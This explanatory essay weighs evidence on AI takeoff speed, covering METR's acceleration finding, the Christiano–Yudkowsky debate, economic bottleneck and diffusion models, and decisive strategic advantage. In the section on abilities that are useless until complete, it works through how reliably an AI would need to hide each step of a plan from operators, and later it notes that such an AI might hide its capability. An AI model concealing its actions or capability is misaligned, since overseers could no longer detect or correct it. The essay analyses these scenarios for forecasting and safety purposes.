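METR's finding allows a rough test of these estimates. AI progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. Cotra reasons that because growth in training compute didn't speed up, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace for total progress to double, perhaps reaching 2.5 or 3 times its old pace. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, for instance, their pace must have tripled. Allowing for other causes of the acceleration, she settles on 2 to 3 times.

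She then assumes that labour and experimental computing have equal weight and that σ is 1, as in the second row of the table. Multiplying research output by 2 to 3 with labour alone then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour has to grow by the square of the increase in output. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must be multiplying the researchers' work by about 10. She means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than nine additional colleagues.

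Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12 times that staff reported, and she calls the agreement surprisingly good. It is weaker support than it looks, because METR puts little trust in the polls and her figure depends on many assumptions. With σ at 2.58, a threefold gain in research output would need only about six times the labour.

With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, however, no amount of labour could do it, because research output could never more than double. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, a tight limit from computing is hard to defend, at least for the year to October 2026. This inference has an important gap, because METR's published statement rules out faster growth in *training* computing, while Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck concerns the chips that run experiments. If Anthropic greatly increased that part of its cluster, or if AI helped it get more from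 each experiment, the limit could be real but not yet reached. METR saw no sign that experimental computing or anything else would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

### Abilities and efficiency have to grow together

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its output per unit of computing on those tasks. It uses this distinction to state a condition for an explosion, in a model that assumes all the tasks must be done.

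If only efficiency grows, AI finishes its share of the tasks almost instantly, and people's speed on the rest limits progress. Given the paper's value for how poorly one task substitutes for another, AI that does 20% of the tasks instantly multiplies research output by at most 1.8. The limit is 5.9 at 50% and about 370 at 90%. If only capability grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion therefore requires returns to research above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

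The estimate of the capability return combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. The central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the central estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew every uncertain input at random, an explosion followed in 49% of runs.

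The 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model omits the computing needed for training and experiments, so 49% would be too high if either is a serious bottleneck.

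The same model can be used to check Cotra's tenfold figure. Even if AI cost nothing to run, it would have to be able to do at least 59% of research tasks to multiply researchers' output by ten. A company could reach that level if AI wrote, tested and debugged most of the code while people chose the projects. But an AI researcher working alone would still fail at the remaining tasks, which fits METR's finding that most of the speed-up comes from assistance.

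Cunningham and colleagues made the same distinction between capability and efficiency in September 2026, but tried to measure how strongly the whole loop responds without modelling separate tasks. They found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later result is consistent with this. In Fermi's uranium pile, each neutron led to some further neutrons even before the reaction could sustain itself. Similarly, suppose each unit of progress lets AI add another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. Total progress then reaches twice what people would have made alone and stays there, so a loop at half its critical strength would double the pace.

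### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most outside forecasters had expected far less acceleration. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the work that Claude leads. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

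Such forecasts depend heavily on whether the speedup compounds. Suppose superintelligence was ten years away at the old pace. If progress stays at twice that pace, it is five years away. If the pace also doubles again after every stretch of progress that used to take two years, the first stretch takes one year, the second takes six months, and all five take a little under two years. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, the pace would have to double more often, or superintelligence would have to be less than ten years away at the old pace.

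According to the argument from diminishing returns, the pace will fall, and METR itself notes that a marked acceleration would normally be surprising for this reason. In Jones's equation, a one-off increase in the effective number of researchers speeds up progress only for a time, because the extra discoveries make the next ones harder. For example, if β = 0.5 and software efficiency had been doubling every six months, AI help that doubled the pace of progress and then stopped growing would leave the pace at about 1.3 times the old one after a year and 1.14 times after two. The company would stay several months ahead of the old trend but would not extend that lead.

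If ideas are getting harder to find at anything like this rate, AI's contribution must have grown during the year to sustain the acceleration, so a year of it means more than a single fast quarter. The staff polls and Anthropic's ratings both rose sharply, and METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased further recently. This evidence is consistent, but we can't tell from one doubling whether the next will come sooner. Todd's extrapolation of the shares also has an obvious weakness, because AI may take over the easiest quarter of research much faster than the hardest.

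AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. METR thinks the index could also understate progress, because it has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. An AI that becomes twice as good each year at well-defined research problems might still be poor at choosing which problems to work on, and a company would need to automate that skill, among others, before it could do research without people.

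McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety thresholds. The most useful figure in it would be the pace of progress in each quarter, adjusted for computing power for experiments. If AI's help stops growing, software progress in the example above would be at about 1.3 times the old rate by October 2027, while overall progress in the compounding example would be at four times the old rate by then.

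## Why gradualists expect a slower change in the world

Even if Anthropic's research now runs at twice its old pace, very little of that speedup has reached the rest of the economy. Gradualists expected something like this, though their reasons differ. Christiano argues that competition between AI developers should make capability itself grow fairly smoothly. Economists who write about bottlenecks and researchers who study how organisations adopt new tools focus mostly on what happens after a capability exists, so they could be right even if capability jumped.

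### Someone sells the worse version first

Christiano starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and usually almost as useful. If many people want the machine, someone will build and sell the worse version first. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, he makes the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because six months of profits would have been enormous. The same reasoning applies to a still cheaper project before that one, so competition produces a series of increasingly capable AIs.

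For this to work, half the money has to buy something that people will pay for, and investors have to know that in advance. So far investors have behaved as Christiano expected, and companies have sold each generation of language models while building the next. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, much of it on data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). When companies are investing this much in search of profitable AI, they are unlikely to leave a cheap and obviously valuable system unbuilt for long.

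Christiano doesn't treat the argument as conclusive. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### Abilities that are useless until complete

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but he denies that those precursors have proportionate effects. He asks which earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today, or which cryptocurrency preceded Bitcoin by a year and carried a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew at a fifth of its speed.

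His example for AI is concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it, but one that could hide everything could act. As with any long job, small gains in reliability matter a great deal. If the operators will stop a hundred-step plan when they notice any step, an AI that hides each step with 95% reliability would complete the plan less than 1% of the time, while one with 99.9% reliability would complete it about 90% of the time. The operators would see no misbehaviour from the less reliable AI and might conclude that it was safe.

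Yudkowsky's commercial examples are weaker than this one. Bitcoin started in January 2009 and had no market price for months, and in May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds. The first thing to cross a threshold usually barely works, so although both ideas were complete at the start, their effects on the world took years to grow.

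Yudkowsky replies that an AI project needn't wait because it could give an exciting new system a hundred times as much computing power. That was easier to imagine in 2021, when he pictured a company's board deciding to spend $100 million on scaling up a result. A project that already uses a hundred thousand chips can't get ten million chips in a few months. But a method that used its existing chips far more efficiently could have much the same effect.

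The two also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the interval could be a month, or even an hour, because a small change can push a feedback loop past its threshold. He again compares this to a uranium pile like Fermi's. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations, whereas an average of 1.001 increases them to about 22 billion.

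AI research differs from this example because people keep adding to it whatever the machines do, which is why a loop at half its critical strength would double the pace. If each unit of progress lets AI add k further units, total progress runs at 1/(1 − k) times the human pace, which is five times when k is 0.8, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. Anyone who could measure the pace would therefore see the threshold coming, but how much warning they got would depend on how fast k rose. If k rose by 0.1 a year, research would take four years to go from twice the human pace to ten times. If AI's own discoveries pushed k up, that might take a few months, and Christiano's mediocre self-improver would have existed but given people little time to react.

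### When 90% of the work takes no time

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave economists a standard way to think about bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). In their model, producing anything takes many different tasks, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Leaving out a term for general technology, the formula is

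Y = (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, X_i is how much of task i gets done, and the integral sums over all the tasks. Here ρ is negative, which gives the scarcest tasks the most influence on the total. The elasticity of substitution from the dispute over chips is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1. When σ is 0, output equals the smallest X_i.

Suppose developing a product takes 90 days of design, programming and paperwork, then 10 days of physical tests. If AI did the first 90 days' work instantly, the total would fall from 100 days to 10, a tenfold speedup. If AI did that work only ten times as fast, the total would be 19 days. Going from a tenfold speedup of that work to an infinite one therefore less than doubles the overall speed.

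In a whole economy, people can move from the automated tasks to the others. With σ at 0, output would again rise tenfold if everyone moved, because ten times as many people would do the remaining tenth of the work. It wouldn't rise at all if nobody could move. With σ at 0.5 and everyone free to move, output would rise a hundredfold, because the economy could make do with relatively less of the scarce tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes slightly easier substitution than that and therefore reaches a figure of about 370 for the same 90%. So bottlenecks don't by themselves keep growth modest.

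Farming shows how bottlenecks have worked so far. Machines do most of the farm work that once occupied most Americans, and farms now account for about 1% of American output. Food became cheap, and people spent their money on things that machines couldn't yet make as cheaply. Aghion and his co-authors show that an economy can keep automating tasks this way and still grow at a steady rate, if machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. If the company removed a tenth of its remaining work every year, it would become about 11% faster every year.

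The result is very different if AI takes over a constant share of the original work, such as ten percentage points a year.

| Share of the work that takes no time | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, and so does going from 90% to 95% automated. In this version, bottlenecks hold growth back for years, and then growth speeds up sharply at the end. Gradualists who rely on the model therefore have to assume that machines will be unable to do some tasks for a long time. These might include physical work and jobs where customers or the law require a person. Aghion and his co-authors accept that runaway growth is possible if machines can do everything.

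*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by learning from data the economy produces. More data alone or more capital alone leads only to finite growth, but the two feed into each other, and together they make output infinite at a finite date even though the tasks are complements. This is possible because a sufficiently productive machine can completely replace a person within any single task. As machines improve, fewer tasks depend on scarce human labour, and the bottlenecks fade. The proof applies to a model in which data eventually makes machines good enough at every task, which a believer in lasting bottlenecks would deny.

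### Invention is only the first delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and adapting organisations and laws to them, which takes much longer. These stages move at different speeds. For example, a hospital can't reorganise its wards every month, even though researchers can publish better methods that often.

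Products take longer than demonstrations because they have to be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They expect failures like this to keep adoption slow in work where mistakes can kill people.

Their main historical example is electricity. Early factories swapped the steam engine for one large electric motor, kept the old layout of shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors would not have shortened the delay much, because it came from having to change buildings, training and management.

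AI needs no new wiring in the home, and people have adopted it faster than electricity or even the internet. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that nearly 40% of working-age Americans were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to general commercial traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most people weren't using the tools for much. The same research implied that AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Both descriptions are accurate, but the share of working hours is a better guide to economic effect than the share of people using AI.

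Christiano thinks the delay in deploying AI will shrink as AI improves. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so he expects systems in between to take an intermediate time. This is plausible for office work. A company has to redesign a job to use a tool that does a fifth of it, but an AI that could do the whole job might start much as a new employee does, with a login and a list of tasks. AI might also plan the reorganisation itself.

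Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Christiano about how quickly the world will adopt AI. He points out that open borders and new housing would already make the world much richer, and that governments forbid much of both. AIs that build houses would run into the same laws. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the other barriers to trade, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when approval and manufacture take most of the time. Although Yudkowsky expects the most sudden jump to superintelligence, he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread slowly.

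Surveys of AI researchers are probably weak evidence that AI would spread slowly once it was capable enough. Sarma and colleagues report a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey told respondents to consider whether automating occupations would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks.

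### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. This is almost the same as the 19% that Christiano's output test treats as a *slow* takeoff, so Nordhaus and Christiano could look at the same decade and disagree about whether the change was sudden.

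The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, but Nordhaus argued that cheaper computing doesn't necessarily speed up growth, because people still need physical goods such as food. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace the other things that production needs. In one simulation, he set the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (such as computers and software) at 1.25 and let capital become 10% more productive each year. Growth rose gradually for decades and exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. When the elasticity is below 1, improvements in computing eventually stop affecting growth.

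He then applied six tests to American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear; the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No; about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes; on trend to reach 80% in about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio had fallen slowly |
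| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes; but more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden gains appear as faster productivity growth outside computing | No |

He chose 80% because growth in his simulation passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reached that level. He also examined spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets. This is the same pattern as in farming, but it slowed overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

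Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data show that half a century of ever cheaper computing had not led to explosive economic growth. They contain almost nothing about systems that can write software or do research, because those systems didn't exist. His own simulation also runs for decades without unusually fast growth before growth takes off, so weak results early on can't rule out a later explosion.

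The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since rerun and extended the exercise. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped two others because they are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus had expected to rise, because the lab expects the ratio to fall in an explosion as each unit of capital produces more and more. The lab added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve.

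According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven of the twelve indicators showed no evidence of an AI-driven takeoff as of May 2026, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The two with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. They closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus had already marked as positive, and the lab describes both as continuing their old upward trends.

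The lab's method makes such results likely. The lab simulates a normal range for each indicator from data up to 2019 but holds the trend flat from 2010, so an old trend that merely continues can count as evidence of takeoff. Any reading in the top fifth of the range counts as at least mild evidence, and chance alone would put two or three of twelve indicators there. Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) show no break.

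Interest rates are the most forward-looking of the twelve. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer them higher interest rates. Real rates are fairly high but within their historical range. Bond investors either don't expect explosive growth or don't know how to trade on it.

### Adoption and spending in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), and *AI and Employment*, by Alex Tabarrok (2026). If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If adoption follows an S-curve, it will take a little over three. Either would be faster than the spread of electric motors,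 but slow compared with AI development, since today's models will have been replaced several times by then. The figure also counts a firm where AI drafts emails the same as one where it runs the accounts. Some recent surveys have found a fall in AI use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

The effects are much larger for some groups of workers. The lab followed 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026 the gap between the two was about 18%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 1.1% a year. Researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same age pattern but found no connection with whether a firm encouraged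 the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

The Federal Reserve (2026) described the economy in July as reorganising around AI, with real effects concentrated in certain areas and limited signs of broad transformation. So far, this fits what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Anthropic put its annualised revenue at over $5 billion in August 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to the single source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). Few companies have grown thirteenfold in a year from so large a base. Yet $65 billion is only about 0.2% of American GDP, and much of that revenue comes from other countries. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring it to nearly 3%, and a second such year to about 35%. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, but these figures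 illustrate the point in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* that AI can grow steadily for years and still seem to enter the economy suddenly at the end.

Not all economists who follow these statistics find them reassuring. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers warned of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen vastly faster. One of the organisers was Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab that found no decisive evidence of takeoff.

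### A leap in the laboratory and a quiet economy

Slow diffusion doesn't rule out a sudden jump in capability, because the jump could happen inside a laboratory while the economy barely moved. Yudkowsky expects something close to this. In his main scenario, world output stays on trend, growing around 5% a year, until a superintelligence abruptly ends the world. He expects research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, and an AI with its own aims would have reason to hide how capable it was.

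The events of 2026 show that AI progress can speed up without a matching change in the economy, at least on a small scale. That year, METR judged that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace of improvement, but American productivity showed no sudden change. It would probably have shown none even if the pace had risen tenfold in September, because customers would not yet have had the resulting models. National statistics therefore don't distinguish steady progress in a laboratory from a sudden jump until the systems are in use.

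Slow diffusion could hold capability back by reducing investment. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic benefits attract investment, and the investment pays for better AI. If customers bought little, the money for chips would eventually run out. At present, investment is well ahead of customer revenue. Four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year. A collapse in investor confidence would slow AI development, but ordinary delays in adoption by hospitals and factories won't while investors remain willing to wait.

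Among the gradualist arguments, Christiano's bears most directly on a jump in capability. Bottlenecks affect such a jump only if they occur within AI research itself, as a shortage of computing for experiments may. Both bottlenecks and slow institutions become important once an AI tries to change the world outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs molecular machines and so needs neither permits nor ordinary factories. If that is possible, slow institutions offer little protection. But even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need time to acquire physical power if it had to order parts, build plants and wait for experiments, and people might notice what it was doing.

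## A single decisive moment or an extended process

Anyone who calls the arrival of superintelligence a moment has to say which event they mean. Writers on the subject have proposed at least five:

- Machines match people at nearly all intellectual work. Kurzweil expects this by 2029.
- AI takes over its own development. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts here.
- Unaided people can no longer follow what is happening. Vinge's singularity is of this kind, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes closest to it.
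- One actor gets far enough ahead to take over the world. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
- People lose the ability to change course. Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return.

One date could stand for all five only if they fell close together. Kurzweil's own two dates are 16 years apart.

### Five dates on one smooth curve

Suppose that AI research speeds up smoothly, doubling its pace every two years. Call the progress made in a year at the starting pace an "old year". At the start, AI is ten old years short of matching people. Human researchers keep contributing one old year of progress per calendar year, and AI supplies the rest. The leading company stays six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a lead worth ten old years would let it dominate everyone else. A treaty to prevent that would take five years to negotiate and put into force.

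All these numbers are invented, but they let us date each candidate. The last column shows the dates if the pace doubles every two months.

| Candidate | What marks it here | Doubling every two years | Doubling every two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last chance to change course | Five years before a decisive advantage | Year 3.9 | About four years before the start |
| AI matches people | Ten old years of progress | Year 4.3 | Month 11 |
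| AI takes over its own development | AI supplies 90% of progress | Year 6.6 | Month 7 |
| Unaided people cannot follow | An old year of progress every month | Year 7.2 | Month 7 |
| Decisive advantage | A lead worth ten old years | Year 8.9 | Month 11 |

On the slower path, the five dates spread over five years, and the last chance to act comes before any event that people would notice. On the faster path, the other four candidates fall within five months of each other, and a historian could reasonably call them one event. Neither path contains a jump, so whether the change looks like a single moment depends on how fast the curve climbs compared with how fast people negotiate treaties, hold elections and learn.

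Davidson's forecast falls between a single decisive moment and an extended process. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The post compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

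### The case for a threshold

Good and Vinge had a reason for singling out the moment when human thinking stops setting the pace of progress. Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do the same at much higher speeds would leave people behind, as people left animals behind. On this view, the moment when that happens matters more than how clever the machines are.

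Vinge's best analogy for the arrival of superintelligence is the rise of humankind, but that took hundreds of thousands of years and looks like a single moment only on the timescale of evolution.

The feedback loop in AI research has an exact threshold, but someone living through the crossing might not notice it. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress every month, and each month's progress lets AI add k times as much the next month. The loop sustains itself once k reaches 1. After a year, monthly progress is about 12 times the human contribution if k is 0.99 and about 14 times if k is 1.01, so the two paths are still hard to tell apart. The gap keeps growing, and after ten years the figures are about 70 and 233.

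Estimates of how close the loop is to that threshold also differ widely. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, September 2026). If his measure corresponds to k, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by at most a quarter. METR's later and very uncertain figures for Anthropic imply that AI multiplies the company's pace by about 1.7, which would make k about 0.4. Because the estimates differ so much, people could probably date the crossing only in retrospect.

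### When a lead becomes control

Gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be a moment in a more practical sense, because one actor could then overrule everyone else. Bostrom, whom Hanson quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, expected one AI project to go through the transition alone and become a "singleton", a single power that rules the world, unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand. He compared the gaps between projects to the years or decades that have separated nations in mastering a technology. If the transition takes only weeks, the leader would finish it before a rival a few months behind could begin.

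Hanson has mainly argued against the idea of a *local* explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the typical scenario, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in the design of its AI. That scenario no longer fits well, because the leading projects now receive a noticeable share of the world's investment. A company that pulled ahead today would not be tiny, but it would have several rivals with similar resources.

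Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He assumed that such a takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to dominate the world. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a company might only have to keep the lead it already had.

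He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If a field produces 10 important ideas a year, a leader with 30 ideas that nobody else has is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

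Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead, although the distance between them grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks. The wind represents published research, so a company that makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses will find it very hard to maintain its time lead.

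The correction affects the table, which assumes that the leader stays six months ahead throughout. If the leader instead kept only the secret discoveries it began with, its lead would shrink to about eight days by year 8.9, and it would never gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thinks the outcome is possible. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage. It could take over a government without fighting a war, through lobbying and activism aided by its technology. One commenter adds that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agrees that this would help the leader but doesn't know whether it would outweigh the effect of a shrinking lead.

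### The case for a process

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that reaching human-level AI would be an event. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has neither property.

They point to the release of OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, which the economist Tyler Cowen thought was AGI, while others saw marginal improvements. They think better definitions won't settle such disputes, because each kind has a serious flaw. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system can do that depends partly on the world around it. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large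 experiments on patients. Definitions based on real understanding refer to something researchers can't easily observe. If the definition is based on a test instead, developers can train a system to pass it without making the system useful.

Part of this prediction has come true. In July 2026 Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, said that AGI or superintelligence was "certainly here", although people still commuted to work and got paid much as before. His post *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence arrived and most people didn't notice. Sosin suggests talking to the AI model Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter.

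This is a low bar for superintelligence. A system can be better than ten clever friends in conversation and still be worse than the best specialists at running a research programme. Its quiet arrival is little evidence of what would follow from a system far better than those specialists at nearly everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that worry by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. They conclude that no level of capability by itself makes it impossible for people to stay in control, and they expect business incentives and regulation to keep AI under supervision.

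The distinction is sound, but it leaves open how quickly people will hand over power. A company that makes money by giving AI systems more freedom has a reason to continue, and its competitors have a reason to follow. The essay also plays down the value of a few months' lead, on the grounds that AI knowledge spreads quickly and the real advantage goes to the country that uses AI best. That argument fits the present pace of progress better than a much faster one. On the slower path in the table, six months bring about half a year of progress at the old pace at the start, and ten years of it by year 8.9. The essay also sets aside military AI, where a short lead might matter most.

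They also concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring some discontinuities in AI's impact, so the world needs early warning of it. Their case is therefore strongest against the claim that human parity is the decisive moment, and much weaker against the claim that the decisive moment comes when AI takes over its own development.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also describes a process, but expects it to lead much further. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In his account, people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He argued that progress is one smooth curve, although it always looks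 vertical ahead and flat behind, and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a blog reply to Altman, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be, though Altman does say that the safety problems have to be solved. Even smooth progress can be too fast for people to adapt to. People got used to chatbots partly because they had months between surprises. Altman himself imagines AI doing a decade of research in a month, which would leave people no time to adjust.

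People can also disagree about whether an extended process has begun, as Vinge expected they would in a soft takeoff. Altman dated the start to 2025 or earlier, while Naam was still asking in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was.

### Gradual from inside, abrupt from outside

People can watch the same curve and correctly see it as more or less abrupt, depending on how often they look. In year 8 on the slower path in the table, an engineer who tries the company's newest system every week sees about four months of progress at the old pace each time. A legislator who last thought about AI in year 4 sees nearly 35 years of progress at the old pace all at once.

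How quickly people can respond also matters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought point out that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. They imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the century compressed into a decade, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and the others would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

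Kurzweil expects people to speed up along with the technology by merging with their machines, and to anyone who did, the change would feel much less sudden. Vinge hoped that tools for amplifying human intelligence would let researchers keep up as events neared a runaway. He thought this could allow some thoughtful control over the transition, though it might not slow it. So the date at which people can no longer follow developments depends on who they are and what tools they have. Researchers with the best unreleased models might keep up for years after everyone else had lost track.

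### Choices that close early

For anyone who wants to influence the outcome, the last date for changing course matters more than the date of any technical achievement. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this date might come years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but other groups will soon release their own and nobody has time to persuade them not to. In another, ordinary AIs have become so profitable that politicians won't slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the risks seriously.

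None of these situations requires a jump. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over years, and that the loss may already have begun. The point of no return would then be a convenient approximation, like the date historians give for the fall of an empire.

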